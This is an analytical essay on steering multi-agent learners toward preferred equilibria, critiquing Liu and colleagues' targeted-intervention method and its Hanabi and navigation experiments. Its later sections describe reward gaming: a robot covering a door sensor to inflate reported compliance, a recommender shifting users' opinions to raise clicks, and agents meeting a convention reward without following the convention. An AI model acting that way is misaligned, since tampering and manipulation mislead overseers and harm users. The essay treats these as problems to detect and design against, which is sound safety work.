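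A coordinator who could privately advise both companies would do a little better. Suppose that in every 19 plays, on average, the coordinator recommends space to both 4 times, speed to A and space to B 6 times, and speed to both 9 times. When A hears "speed", B is on space in 6 cases out of 15, which is exactly A's tipping point of 0.4. When B hears "space", A is on space in 4 cases out of 10, which is exactly B's tipping point. Neither company gains by ignoring the advice, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

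| What the designer can do | Highest probability of A on speed and B on space |
|---|---|
| Select one of the original equilibria | 0.24 |
| Advise both companies, who follow only if it suits them | 0.32 |
| Commit A to a rule | 0.6 if B breaks the tie favourably, otherwise just below |

If B is free to choose, no arrangement can exceed 0.6, because B is willing to choose space only if A is on space in at least 40 per cent of those cases.

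Liu and colleagues' definition of the causal effect covers only the first row, since it averages over a subset of the original equilibria. Their training formula would also cover the third row. A designer should know which of the two they are relying on, because an outcome that depends on a commitment may disappear when the commitment ends.

### Leaders and followers

Economists study the same situation as a leader-follower game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond to it. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) find that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs in games with one follower form an interval. In generic games, which have no coincidental ties among the payoffs, this interval is a single value. The payoffs are at least as good for the leader as its payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the game without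 commitment. The published version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), extends the analysis to a wider class of strategies.

If we treat the designer as a leader who gets 1 for the desired combination and 0 for anything else, the warehouse example has a single value, 0.6. The leadership game has an equilibrium only if B breaks the tie in the designer's favour, since otherwise the designer would always want to move $q$ a little closer to 0.4. There would be an interval of values if B earned the same from space and speed whatever A did. If company A then led on its own behalf, it could end up with anything from 5 to 9, depending on how B responded.

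For a leader that maximises its own payoff, committing and selecting sometimes lead to the same outcome. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the best commitment in a non-degenerate two-player game is a single action, then that action and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium. A maximises its own payoff by committing to choose space every time. B responds with space, and the result is OO.

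When the game is finite, favourable tie-breaking guarantees the upper semicontinuity that Liu and colleagues assume. If a sequence of commitments and the equilibrium responses to them both converge, the limiting responses are an equilibrium under the limiting commitment. This is because no follower could gain by deviating at any point in the sequence, and expected payoffs change continuously with the policies. Followers break ties in the designer's favour, so the equilibrium they choose at the limit is at least as good for the designer as the limiting responses. Unfavourable tie-breaking gives lower semicontinuity instead, which guarantees that a worst commitment exists but not a best one.

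Ties are much more serious when there is more than one follower, because the followers may have several equilibria among themselves. Suppose three robots share a corridor and each earn 10 if they all keep to the same side, and 0 otherwise. The designer commits robot A to the left. Everybody earns 10 if B and C also keep left. But B and C both keeping right is an equilibrium too, even though everybody then earns 0, because neither can do better by switching sides alone. The same commitment is therefore worth 10 or 0, depending on which equilibrium B and C reach, and no small change to A's rule will determine which one that is.

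Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, study this problem for followers who do not randomise. They calculate the leader's payoff when the followers settle on the best equilibrium for the leader and when they settle on the worst. These two values are the tightest bounds on the leader's payoff that don't assume which equilibrium the followers will play.

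The top of the range is easy to compute, but computing the bottom is NP-hard with two followers. With three or more, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. Coniglio and colleagues also show that with unfavourable ties the problem has, in general, a least upper bound but no maximum. Their algorithm computes this bound and, if no commitment attains it, finds one within a user-chosen tolerance $\alpha$ of it. In the warehouse with one follower, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow $q = 0.41$.

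They also describe how von Stengel and Zamir deal with unfavourable ties when there is one follower, which is to let the leader ignore any response that is optimal only on a lower-dimensional subset of the leader's possible commitments. Suppose B had a third option that gave it a payoff of 6.6 if A chose space and 4.6 if A chose speed. This option would tie with the other two at $q = 0.4$ and be worse than one of them at every other $q$, so a cautious designer shouldn't plan on B choosing it.

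### How large the secondary reward must be

Liu and colleagues' method gives A an extra reward instead of a commitment. They claim that the team then reaches the preferred equilibrium if every agent maximises its own utility, but this is true only when the extra reward is large enough.

In the warehouse, the claim holds if A's bonus for choosing space is above 2. A then chooses space whatever B does, B follows, and OO is the only equilibrium. With a bonus of 1, however, both companies earn 5 when they both choose speed (SS). A would earn 4 by switching to space alone, and B would earn 3 by doing the same. Each company is maximising its own utility given what the other does, so they stay in SS, contrary to the claim. At exactly 2, A is indifferent between staying in SS and switching, and SS is still an equilibrium.

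The bonus must exceed what the targeted agent would lose by unilaterally leaving the unwanted equilibrium. This loss depends on how the designer divides the task reward. If each company's task reward were their joint earnings, as in Liu and colleagues' team games, A leaving SS would lower that reward from 10 to 9, and any bonus above 1 would be enough. In the corridor with two robots, the bonus must exceed 10.

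A bonus that large can harm task performance. Suppose robot A can also crawl along the left side, which raises the secondary outcome from 1 to 2 but cuts the task reward from 10 to 5. The designer gives a bonus of $b$ per unit of the secondary outcome.

- If $b$ is below 5, both robots keeping right remains an equilibrium. A would give up 10 and gain at most $2b$ by moving to the left alone.
- If $b$ is above 5, A prefers crawling to driving normally on the left, because $5 + 2b$ is more than $10 + b$.

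No value of $b$ removes the unwanted equilibrium and also protects the task. A weight small enough to act as a tie-breaker is too small to move A away from a habit it shares with its partner. The designer can avoid this problem by giving A a flat bonus of more than 10 for keeping left at any speed, so that A gains nothing by crawling. Alternatively, the designer can reward A only while its partner is still on the wrong side.

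### Paying agents to move

The idea of paying a player only when the others deviate comes from work on k-implementation, in which an outside party promises payments that make a chosen set of actions dominant. An action is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other players do, and strictly dominant if it is always better. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the outside party can make the actions in any equilibrium without randomisation weakly dominant by promising payments that it never has to make while the players stay in that equilibrium.

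Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, extend this to players who learn over many rounds. They assume that each player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is how much better the player would have done with the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight. This assumption is mild, and several standard learning algorithms satisfy it, but it does not ensure a good outcome by itself. In a game they use as an illustration, learners from three of four starting points converge on the worse of two equilibria.

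A mediator watches the play and can add payments but cannot take anything away. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each player receives

- nothing if it does not play its target action,
- $\alpha$ if it does and so does everybody else, and
- $1 + \alpha$ if it does and somebody else does not.

The larger payment compensates a player for having partners who are out of place. The small payment $\alpha$ makes the target action strictly dominant, since a merely weak advantage would allow a player to do something else without regret. If $n$ players have regret of at most $R(T)$ after $T$ rounds, the mediator sets

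$$\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment to each player and the gap between actual and target play are then both at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, once $T$ is large enough that $\alpha \le 1$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

This rate is slow. For two players with $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the bound allows up to 28 per cent of rounds to be off target after 10,000 rounds, and up to 2.8 per cent after 100 million. But the bound covers every game of this type, including those in which the target is only just an equilibrium.

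The warehouse game allows a stronger guarantee, even if the designer pays only A. Suppose that A receives 3 whenever it chooses space and B chooses speed, and that each company's regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$. Let $N_{OS}$ be the number of rounds in which A chose space and B chose speed, and define the other counts in the same way. Comparing each company's results with what it would have earned by always choosing space gives

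$$3N_{SO} + N_{SS} \le \sqrt{T} \quad\text{for A, and}\quad 3N_{OS} - 2N_{SS} \le \sqrt{T} \quad\text{for B.}$$

The companies therefore miss OO in at most $2\sqrt{T}$ rounds, and the designer pays at most $3\sqrt{T}$ in total. Over 10,000 rounds, that is at most 200 missed rounds and 300 in payments. An unconditional bonus of 3 for choosing space would give the same bound on missed rounds but cost at least 29,700. The difference matters even in a simulator, where no money is spent, because a conditional reward falls to zero at the preferred equilibrium and no longer competes with the task there.

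A fixed total budget is not enough, however long the game lasts. Zhang and colleagues prove this by considering players who stay in the worse equilibrium unless the payments make leaving worthwhile. Each departure costs the mediator at least a certain amount, so a fixed budget pays for only a limited number of them. In every other round the players play the worse equilibrium, where they have no regret because each is responding optimally to the other.

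This limits when an intervention in the warehouse can be temporary. Learners who change only when they benefit from it will keep choosing space after the designer withdraws. But low regret alone doesn't stop a pair of learners from drifting back to speed together.

### Sequential games and advice

Steering is harder when players move in sequence and the mediator sees only the moves they make. In one of Zhang and colleagues' games, each player can hunt a stag or a hare. In most rounds, only one player, picked at random, makes a choice, and gets 0.5 for the hare or 0 for the stag. In the remaining rounds, all the players choose in turn. They each get 1 if everybody chooses the stag, but as soon as one player chooses the hare, the round ends and nobody gets anything.

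Suppose everybody is hunting hares. To get a player to switch to hunting the stag without also paying that player in the good equilibrium, the mediator has to pay at points in the game that play rarely reaches. With $n$ players, the payment must exceed about $n/2$, so no fixed limit on the payment per round works for every game of this kind.

| What the mediator sees | Payment per round | Rate for average payment and distance from the target |
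|---|---|---|
| Every player's full strategy, or simultaneous moves | Limited | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Only the moves made in a sequential game | Grows like $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ |
| Full strategies or simultaneous moves, with the target computed during play | Limited | $T^{-1/6}$ |

To improve the bound tenfold, the mediator needs 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate and 100 million times as many at the second. The first rate applies to a designer who trains agents in a simulator and can inspect their policies, while the second applies to someone watching cars at a junction, who sees only what the drivers do.

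The table's last row covers a mediator that starts with an objective instead of a known equilibrium and works out the best equilibrium while steering the players towards it. Here the mediator also advises each player by recommending an action. Zhang and colleagues prove that payments alone can fail if the best equilibrium is mixed, but that adding advice lets the mediator steer players to mixed equilibria and to a broad class of correlated ones. Advice resembles the input that Liu and colleagues add to the targeted agent's decision, but Zhang and colleagues' mediator advises and pays all the players.

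The closest guarantee for guiding only some of the players comes from a protocol that Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues published in 2014. According to Zhang and colleagues, the protocol gives advice to a subset of players and assumes they obey it at first, even against their own interest, while the others repeatedly switch to their best responses. The guarantee covers certain classes of games and is only for an approximately optimal state. This result is weaker, even though it relies on stronger assumptions about behaviour than low regret.

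### A checklist for the designer

Liu and colleagues' proposition covers only one of the conditions that targeted intervention needs. For the others, there are either proofs from different settings or no proofs at all.

| Condition | What is proved, and by whom | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A best intervention exists | Liu and colleagues prove it for a compact set of pre-strategies and an upper semicontinuous probability. Coniglio and colleagues show that it can fail when ties go against the leader. | Keep clear of tipping points and accept a small loss. |
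| The targeted agent can influence the outcome | No general proof. A relevance graph can show that no other agent's decision depends on the candidate's rule, but not how strong a dependence is. | Change the agent's rule in a simulator and measure the others' response. |
| The secondary outcome does not conflict with the task | Liu and colleagues assume it. | Compare the best task reward with and without the secondary outcome. |
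| The other agents respond as assumed | Liu and colleagues assume it. Several learning algorithms provably have the low regret that Zhang and colleagues require. | Check that the others are still learning, and look for further equilibria among them. |
| Learning reaches the preferred equilibrium | Zhang and colleagues prove it, with rates, when a mediator pays every player. Liu and colleagues have no such proof for their trained pre-policy. | Train from many starting points and count how often the team gets there. |

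## Training the chosen agent and what the experiments found

Liu and colleagues rely on simulations of two games to show that training can reach the preferred equilibrium. In one game, three agents spread out over three landmarks. The other is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In both, one agent gets an extra neural network, the pre-policy, and a reward for a secondary outcome. They compare its team with teams that lack the pre-policy, the reward or both.

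### The training procedure

At every time step, the program does the following for the targeted agent:

1. It takes the secondary reward from the previous step, such as minus the agent's distance to a chosen landmark.
2. It feeds this number and the agent's current observation into the pre-policy, which outputs a list of numbers called the guidance embedding.
3. It feeds the same observation into the graph network, which passes information between linked features and averages the result into a second list of numbers.
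4. It feeds the observation into the agent's ordinary network, as it would without any guidance.
5. It joins the three outputs and passes them to the part of the agent that evaluates actions.
6. Once the agent has acted, it adds the new secondary reward to the task reward. Training then adjusts all three networks together to increase the total.

Each agent has its own network parameters. If the agents shared a network, as they often do in this kind of research, training the targeted agent would also change the others directly, so the experiment could not show whether they had adapted to its behaviour.

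Separating the rewards is harder with some learning algorithms. VDN, for example, adds up the agents' estimates of future reward and trains the sum on a single team reward. If the secondary reward is part of that team reward, it affects what every agent learns. Liu and colleagues write that the summed reward guides the learning of the entire system, so it is unclear whether only the targeted agent receives the secondary reward, as their theory specifies.

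The guidance signal is the score for what the agent has just done, and doesn't specify what it should do next. In the navigation game, it adds little to an observation that already includes the landmarks' positions. In Hanabi, it is zero whenever the agent has just complied. The theory allows many signals, but each training run uses only one secondary outcome, so the experiments don't test whether a designer could move a trained team from one convention to another by changing the signal.

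How the guidance reaches the agent depends on the algorithm. Value-based algorithms estimate the return from each available action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. The guidance embedding feeds into these estimates, so it can change what the agent does. Policy-based algorithms have an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates returns. Liu and colleagues write that the embedding goes to the critic in these algorithms, but a critic normally only helps to train the actor and isn't used afterwards. The theory defines the pre-policy as an input to the agent's decisions, but unless the actor also receives the embedding, the pre-policy can only influence what the agent learns.

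### From the theory to the code

In theory the designer maximises the probability of a target total $u^*$, whereas training maximises the average return. Liu and colleagues connect the two through Bayes' rule:

$$P(\sigma \mid U_{tot}=u^*, do(\sigma_{pre})) \;\propto\; P_{\mathcal{M}[\sigma]}(U_{tot}=u^*)\,P(\sigma \mid do(\sigma_{pre})).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the agents were using the joint policy $\sigma$, given the pre-strategy and that they reached the target. Liu and colleagues propose to maximise this probability. For a fixed pre-strategy, this finds the joint policy that most probably produced the success. But it is a poor way to choose between pre-strategies, because the left-hand side equals the right-hand side divided by the probability of success, which the designer wants to increase.

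Suppose that one pre-strategy leads the warehouse companies to both choose space (OO) in 10 per cent of training runs and to both choose speed in the rest. They can reach the target of 18 only by playing OO, so the probability of OO given success is 1. Another pre-strategy leads to OO in 90 per cent of runs and to the mixed equilibrium in the rest. The mixed equilibrium also produces 18 occasionally, so the probability of OO given success is $0.9/0.916 \approx 0.98$. The first pre-strategy is better by this measure, although it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the second. Training avoids this problem by maximising the return directly, but the equation doesn't justify replacing the target with an average.

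The code also puts a weight on the secondary reward, which the theory's plain sum does not. The settings were as follows.

| Game | Algorithm | Training steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, fixed landmark | IQL, VDN | 2 million | 0.6 |
| Navigation, farthest landmark | IQL, VDN | 2 million | 0.2 |
| Navigation | QMIX | 2 million | 0.2 |
| Navigation | IPPO | 10 million | 0.2 |
| Hanabi | PQN | 1 billion | 0.02 |
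| Hanabi | IPPO, MAPPO | 1 billion | 0.035 |

IQL, VDN, QMIX and PQN are value-based. IQL trains agents independently, while VDN and QMIX train them together. PQN comes in an independent version and a VDN version. IPPO and MAPPO are policy-based, and MAPPO's critic uses shared information during training.

Liu and colleagues give one weight for each setting, so the paper doesn't show how sensitive the results are to that weight. They ran the baselines with the same hyperparameters as their own method. If they tuned those hyperparameters on guided agents, the baselines were at a disadvantage.

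### The navigation game

Three agents move around a plane and try to cover three landmarks without colliding. Liu and colleagues tried two secondary rewards for one of them, the targeted agent.

With the fixed landmark, the agent receives a higher reward the closer it is to the landmark that comes first in its observation, whose position is random in each episode. With the farthest landmark, the target can change at every step. The program measures each landmark's distance to the nearer of the two teammates and picks the landmark with the largest distance. If these distances are 1, 2 and 3 units, the third landmark is the target, and a targeted agent half a unit away from it receives −0.5 before weighting.

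The agents can cover the landmarks in six ways, two of which put the targeted agent on the fixed landmark. All six are equally good once the agents are in place, so the game appears to meet the non-conflict condition if only final positions count. However, the standard version of this game scores coverage at every step, so time spent travelling reduces the reward. When the targeted agent starts beside another landmark, the best plan may be for it to stay there. If the positions are random, then by symmetry the quickest way to cover the landmarks puts the targeted agent on the fixed one in only a third of episodes. In the others, the team earns less task reward by achieving the secondary outcome than it would with perfect play.

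Guidance can still help agents that don't play perfectly. In a simplified example where each of three agents picks a landmark at random, the team covers all three landmarks in $6/27$, or 22 per cent, of cases. The chance stays at 22 per cent if the targeted agent always goes to the first landmark and the others still choose at random among all three. It rises to 50 per cent if the others learn to avoid the first landmark, so the whole improvement comes from their response.

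The fixed landmark is better evidence than the farthest one that the designer can obtain an outcome the task alone would not produce. When the teammates are standing on two landmarks, the one farthest from them still needs covering, so a team that plays well produces the secondary outcome anyway. Liu and colleagues found that the unguided teams' secondary returns rose during training with the farthest landmark but not with the fixed one.

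### Hanabi and its conventions

In Hanabi, each player sees the other players' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5 in every colour. The team builds one pile per colour in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a teammate a hint about a colour or number. Discarding returns a token. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and its score drops to zero if it loses every life.

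Since hints are scarce, good teams develop conventions that let an action convey more than its literal content. A convention works only if the partner shares it, so Hanabi is a natural test of equilibrium selection. The main experiments use two players, and the secondary reward penalises the targeted agent for breaking one of two conventions.

- **5 Save** protects the 5s, which the team can't replace. If a teammate holds a 5 that nobody has hinted at, the targeted agent loses 1 for giving any hint other than the number 5 or the colour of such a card.
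- **The Chop** makes discards predictable. The agent should discard its rightmost card that has received no hint. It loses 2 for discarding a different card, and 1 for discarding when all its cards have received hints.

The penalties are very small compared with the score. At a weight of 0.02, the targeted agent would have to break 5 Save 50 times before the penalties added up to one point of score, and at 0.035 about 29 times. Like a small bonus in the corridor, such a penalty can break ties but won't move an agent away from a convention it already shares with its partner, so the guidance has to work early in training.

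### Guided and unguided teams

Liu and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and report means with 95 per cent confidence intervals. They plot the returns as curves but give no table of final scores, and the README for their code contains no results. The findings below therefore include the direction of each difference, as Liu and colleagues describe it, but not its size.

Teams guided by the full method or by the secondary reward alone earned higher task returns than unguided teams in both games. In navigation, IQL agents with the full method did about as well on the task as agents trained together with VDN. In Hanabi, guided independent learners matched or beat learners with centralised training.

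Liu and colleagues interpret this as confirmation of their relevance graphs. But the navigation agents move simultaneously and share a task reward, so the cycle remains in the navigation task. The targeted agent's predictability is a more likely explanation, which they suggest for the fixed landmark.

The method's advantage also depends on whether the agents in the unguided team share parameters. It generally did much better than teams with separate parameters on both the task and the secondary outcome, although the difference was smaller for IPPO with The Chop. Compared with teams that shared parameters, it was often only about as good. The paper's claim that the method consistently outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

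Sharing parameters probably helps for reasons unrelated to steering. A network shared by three agents learns from the experience of all of them. In Hanabi, players that run the same network also mean the same thing by a hint. A designer who cares only about the task could get much of the benefit by sharing parameters. The method is more useful when agents can't exchange parameters, which Liu and colleagues consider the more realistic case, or when the designer wants a particular convention.

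### The secondary reward without the pre-policy

To test what the pre-policy contributes, Liu and colleagues removed it but still rewarded the targeted agent for the secondary outcome. Both versions scored highly on that outcome, so the reward was enough to produce it, but the version with the pre-policy earned a notably higher task return. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pre-policy helps the agent pursue the secondary outcome without forgetting the task.

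The gain could have a simpler explanation, because removing the pre-policy also takes away one of the agent's inputs, the previous secondary reward, and makes its network smaller. With PQN in Hanabi, the pre-policy has a hidden layer of 512 units, as wide as the layers of the agent's ordinary network, and this extra capacity alone might improve play. One test would be to keep the pre-policy but feed it a constant in place of the signal. If the task return stayed the same, the signal would not be responsible for the gain. Another test would be to feed the previous secondary reward straight into the agent's ordinary network, to see whether the information helps without the additional module.

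Liu and colleagues describe the graph network as part of their method, but it is unclear whether the unguided teams also had one. They call the unguided baseline standard and unmodified, but also write that it has the same architecture as their method apart from the pre-policy and the secondary reward. If the baseline had no graph network, some of the gain could come from processing the observation better. Training four versions, with and without the graph network and with and without the pre-policy, would separate the two contributions.

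### Guiding every agent

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with guiding the whole team. For policy-based algorithms, they adapted LIIR, which learns an intrinsic reward for each agent. For value-based algorithms, they adapted LAIES, which rewards agents for affecting external states. Targeting one agent gave higher task returns than either adapted method. They attributed the difference to conflicts between the agents' goals.

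LIIR and LAIES guide more agents than the landmark and convention rewards do, but they also reward different behaviour. A team could therefore do worse with LAIES because its reward suits Hanabi less well than 5 Save does, rather than because more players receive it.

A fairer test would give the 5 Save penalty to both players. Their goals don't conflict, because the same rule suits both. The code has a setting for guiding two agents this way, and the README shows how to switch it on. In navigation, a coordinator could assign each agent a different landmark. This would settle who goes where, though with some extra travel, and it would probably be hard to do better by guiding a single agent. The case for targeting one agent is stronger where the designer can't reach the others, as at the traffic junction.

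### Four players and unequal agents

In four-player Hanabi, where coordination is harder, the targeted agent is one of four players instead of one of two. With the VDN version of PQN, the team with a guided player scored significantly higher than an unguided team and one with global guidance. Liu and colleagues also plotted the version without the pre-policy, but they don't claim a significant gain over it in the text. The results support the idea that one guided player can help a larger team, but are weaker evidence that the pre-policy is necessary.

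In the test with unequal agents, one fast IQL agent and two of normal speed played the navigation game. Guiding a normal agent worked slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the hardest part is coordinating the two slower agents, so making one of them more predictable helps more.

The choice of secondary reward might also explain the result. The fast agent can reach any landmark quickly, so it is most useful when it goes to whichever one the others have left uncovered, and a reward for reaching a fixed landmark would discourage that. Testing both secondary rewards with the fast agent as the target could distinguish these explanations. If guiding the agent helped much more with the farthest-landmark reward than with the fixed-landmark reward, the choice of reward would matter as well as the choice of agent.

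### Noisy observations

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of noise in two-player Hanabi by adding random errors to the agents' beliefs about the cards. They used The Chop and the VDN version of PQN. In the table, "separate parameters" and "shared parameters" refer to the unguided teams.

| When the noise occurred | Scale of noise | Task return of the guided team | Adherence to The Chop |
|---|---|---|---|
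| Training and testing | 0.2 | Generally higher than unguided | Remained effective |
| Training only | 0.05 | Higher than unguided | Similar to separate parameters |
| Testing only | 0.02 | Similar to shared parameters | No significant advantage over separate parameters |

The method coped best with the largest amount of noise, which was present throughout training and testing. Its advantage on the secondary outcome disappeared when the noise was much smaller but differed between training and testing. Because the amount of noise also varied between the three tests, they don't show how much of the loss came from when the noise was present, but repeating them with the same amount of noise would.

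The loss of adherence is somewhat surprising, because The Chop depends on which cards have received hints and not on what the cards are likely to be. An agent that had learned exactly this rule could ignore errors in its beliefs as long as it could still tell which cards had hints. The trained agent's discards therefore seem to have depended on more than the rule. The loss matters to a designer who trains a team in a simulator and then uses it elsewhere, because the two settings will almost certainly differ. At a noise scale of 0.02, the smallest that Liu and colleagues tried, the team kept no clear advantage on the secondary outcome.

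### What the adherence score measures

The evidence that an agent follows a convention is its return from the reward used to teach it that convention. A high return shows that training worked, but the agent may have scored well without doing what the designer intended.

An agent can get a perfect score on the 5 Save reward without ever saving a 5. The reward penalises only hints, so the agent can play or discard a card whenever its teammate holds an unhinted 5. The task reward limits this behaviour, because a team needs hints to do well, but the agent could still hint less often in the situations the convention is meant for. A hint about the 5's colour also satisfies the 5 Save reward, but a teammate who learns that a card is red doesn't learn that it is a 5, and may still discard it.

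A separate measure would help. In Hanabi, one could count the 5s the team loses to discards, and how often a player knows a card is a 5 before having to choose a discard. In navigation, one could record the share of episodes that end with the targeted agent on its landmark and the teammates on the other two.

The adherence score also covers only the targeted agent's actions. Liu and colleagues claim that guiding one agent leads the whole team to a preferred solution, so the partner's behaviour matters just as much. The designer could score the partner's hints and discards by the same rule, without using that score for training. If the partner's adherence also rose, that would be direct evidence that the convention had spread. If it didn't, the partner might still have learned to interpret the targeted agent's actions correctly, which could be enough to improve the team's game score.

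Liu and colleagues call the high, stable secondary return strong evidence that the players converged on the desired Nash equilibrium. They also suggest that unguided teams, whose secondary returns were low, were probably stuck in inferior equilibria. Neither conclusion follows from the return, and they didn't test whether any agent could gain by changing its policy. A low secondary return means only that the agent doesn't follow this convention. It could be following a different one that works equally well, and the good task scores of some unguided teams with shared parameters suggest this can happen.

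### Tests that would settle the question

**Switching the guidance off.** After training, one could replace the guidance embedding with its average value. A drop in adherence would indicate that the agent's behaviour depends on the signal. Setting the embedding to zero would be less informative, because the agent may never have received that value in training and could fail simply because it is unfamiliar. The test applies only if the embedding is used to choose actions, because removing an embedding that only the critic uses does not change behaviour after training.

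A stricter version would also remove the secondary reward and let all the agents keep learning from the task reward. If the team kept the convention, the designer could withdraw after steering it there, as in the warehouse once both companies have chosen space. If the convention faded, that would mean it depended on the secondary reward. The designer should run this long enough to detect slow drift, since an agent that is indifferent between two conventions has no reason either to leave the preferred one or to keep it.

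A designer could test for an equilibrium by freezing every agent but one and retraining that one to maximise its own utility. Suppose a Hanabi team averages 20 points. If retraining the untargeted partner with a frozen teammate raises the average to 23, the original policies were not an equilibrium. If the average stays near 20, they may have been, although the retraining could have missed a better response. The designer should then retrain the targeted agent, once with its secondary reward and once without it. If it deviates only without the secondary reward, the team's policies may have been an equilibrium of the guided game, but they were not an equilibrium of the original game.

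An equilibrium can pass the deviation test without being the preferred one. For example, two warehouse companies that both choose speed would pass. The designer also needs a measure of the secondary outcome that doesn't rely on the training reward.

Agents that always train together can develop habits that work only with each other but look like a general convention. To test for this with five seeds of two-player Hanabi, one could pair each targeted agent with the partner from every run. This gives 25 pairs, 20 of which have never played together. If every run had learned the same convention, the new pairs should score nearly as well as the original ones. A large drop would mean that the teams also relied on habits specific to their own run. Repeating the test with unguided teams would show how much of the compatibility comes from the guidance. Liu and colleagues list adaptation to unknown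 teammates as future work.

The theory is about the probability that a team reaches the preferred equilibrium, and five runs are too few to estimate it well. Even if all five succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 55 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is above 90 per cent would take 29 successes in 29 runs. An average return may also fail to distinguish a team that always does fairly well from one that usually does very well but sometimes fails, so it would help to report each run's outcome separately. The code is public, and Liu and colleagues put a typical Hanabi training run at about an hour on a single graphics card, so 29 runs with different seeds would take little more than a day.

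## Checking how the secondary outcome was produced

A team can achieve the secondary outcome in every training run in a way the designer would reject. Liu and colleagues maximise a total causal effect, which includes every path from the policy to the outcome. For example, the policy may change a sensor reading by affecting the sensor itself, or change people's choices by affecting what they want.

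Suppose a sensor reports whether the fire door is clear, and the secondary reward depends on that report. Under the robot's current policy, the door is clear on 30 per cent of shifts and the sensor is always right. Policy 1 keeps the door clear on 40 per cent of shifts, but it also leaves a box over the sensor on a third of shifts, chosen at random, and a covered sensor always reports "clear". Policy 2 keeps the door clear on 50 per cent of shifts and never touches the sensor.

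Under policy 1, the sensor reports a blocked door only when the door is blocked and the sensor is uncovered, which happens on $0.6 \times 2/3 = 40$ per cent of shifts. It reports "clear" on the other 60 per cent.

| | Door clear | Sensor reports "clear" | Total effect on the report | Effect through the door only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present policy** | 0.30 | 0.30 | | |
| **Policy 1** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
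| **Policy 2** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Maximising the total effect selects policy 1, although 0.20 of its 0.30 total effect comes from tampering. Maximising only the effect through the door selects policy 2.

Effects along separate paths don't always add up to the total. If policy 1 covered the sensor but left the door as it was, the report would rise from 0.30 to 0.53. This effect is 0.23 instead of 0.20 because there would be more blocked doors to hide. A designer who divides up a total effect therefore has to say what they are holding fixed.

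Inspecting the door in person would expose policy 1. After 100 random inspections, the share of shifts with a clear door would typically be about four standard errors below the share the sensor reported. Choosing policy 2 instead lowers the reported share by 0.10 and raises the true share by the same amount. It may also reduce the number of deliveries, since covering a sensor is probably quicker than keeping a doorway clear all day.

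### Which variables an agent gains by controlling

A designer can look for such paths before training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for influence diagrams in which every arrow is causal. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can change its utility by influencing $X$. Let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the utility if decision $d$ affected only $X$, and everything else followed from the agent's usual policy. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

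$$E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D],$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent knows when it decides.

They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. In the warehouse, one such path runs from the robot's action through the door to the report and the reward, and another runs through the state of the sensor. The robot may therefore have an incentive to control either the door or the sensor.

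The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. A user's original opinions affect the clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no incentive to try. It can change the user's later opinions, which also affect the clicks. If emotional users are more predictable, for instance, the system might get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong feelings.

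Everitt and colleagues propose to reward the system for predicted clicks instead. A separately trained model would predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. The system would then gain no reward from changing those opinions, but would still be rewarded for recommending posts the user likes. This fails if the model learns from users whose opinions the posts have already changed, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

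The test doesn't detect side effects. A robot that gets no reward for noise has no incentive to make it, but it may still be loud. Similarly, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility.

The test also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it depends on a correct diagram. It covers only one decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. This limit is serious for targeted intervention, where the designer wants one agent to influence another. If the other agent were a person, the designer would have to accept some kinds of influence, such as making an option more rewarding, and rule out others, such as deception.

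### Rewarding only the accepted paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this analysis into a training objective. It divides the environment into a robust state $S$, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate state $Z$, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. A state is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to write and manipulating it can easily do damage. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. A sensor can be delicate for a different reason, which is that the designer knows how it should work, but once covered it can't provide the evidence needed to penalise the robot.

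To score a possible action $a$, the method does the following:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, such as carrying on past the sensor.
2. Work out how the delicate state would have developed after the default action. Call this $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. Calculate the return from $a$ with the delicate state held at $Z_{\bar a}$, while the robust state responds to $a$ as usual.
4. Choose the action with the highest return.

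The objective is $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$, where $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. An action can't raise its score by changing $Z$, because the calculation uses the same $Z_{\bar a}$ for every action. In the fire door example, the method would score both policies with the sensor uncovered, giving effects of 0.10 and 0.20.

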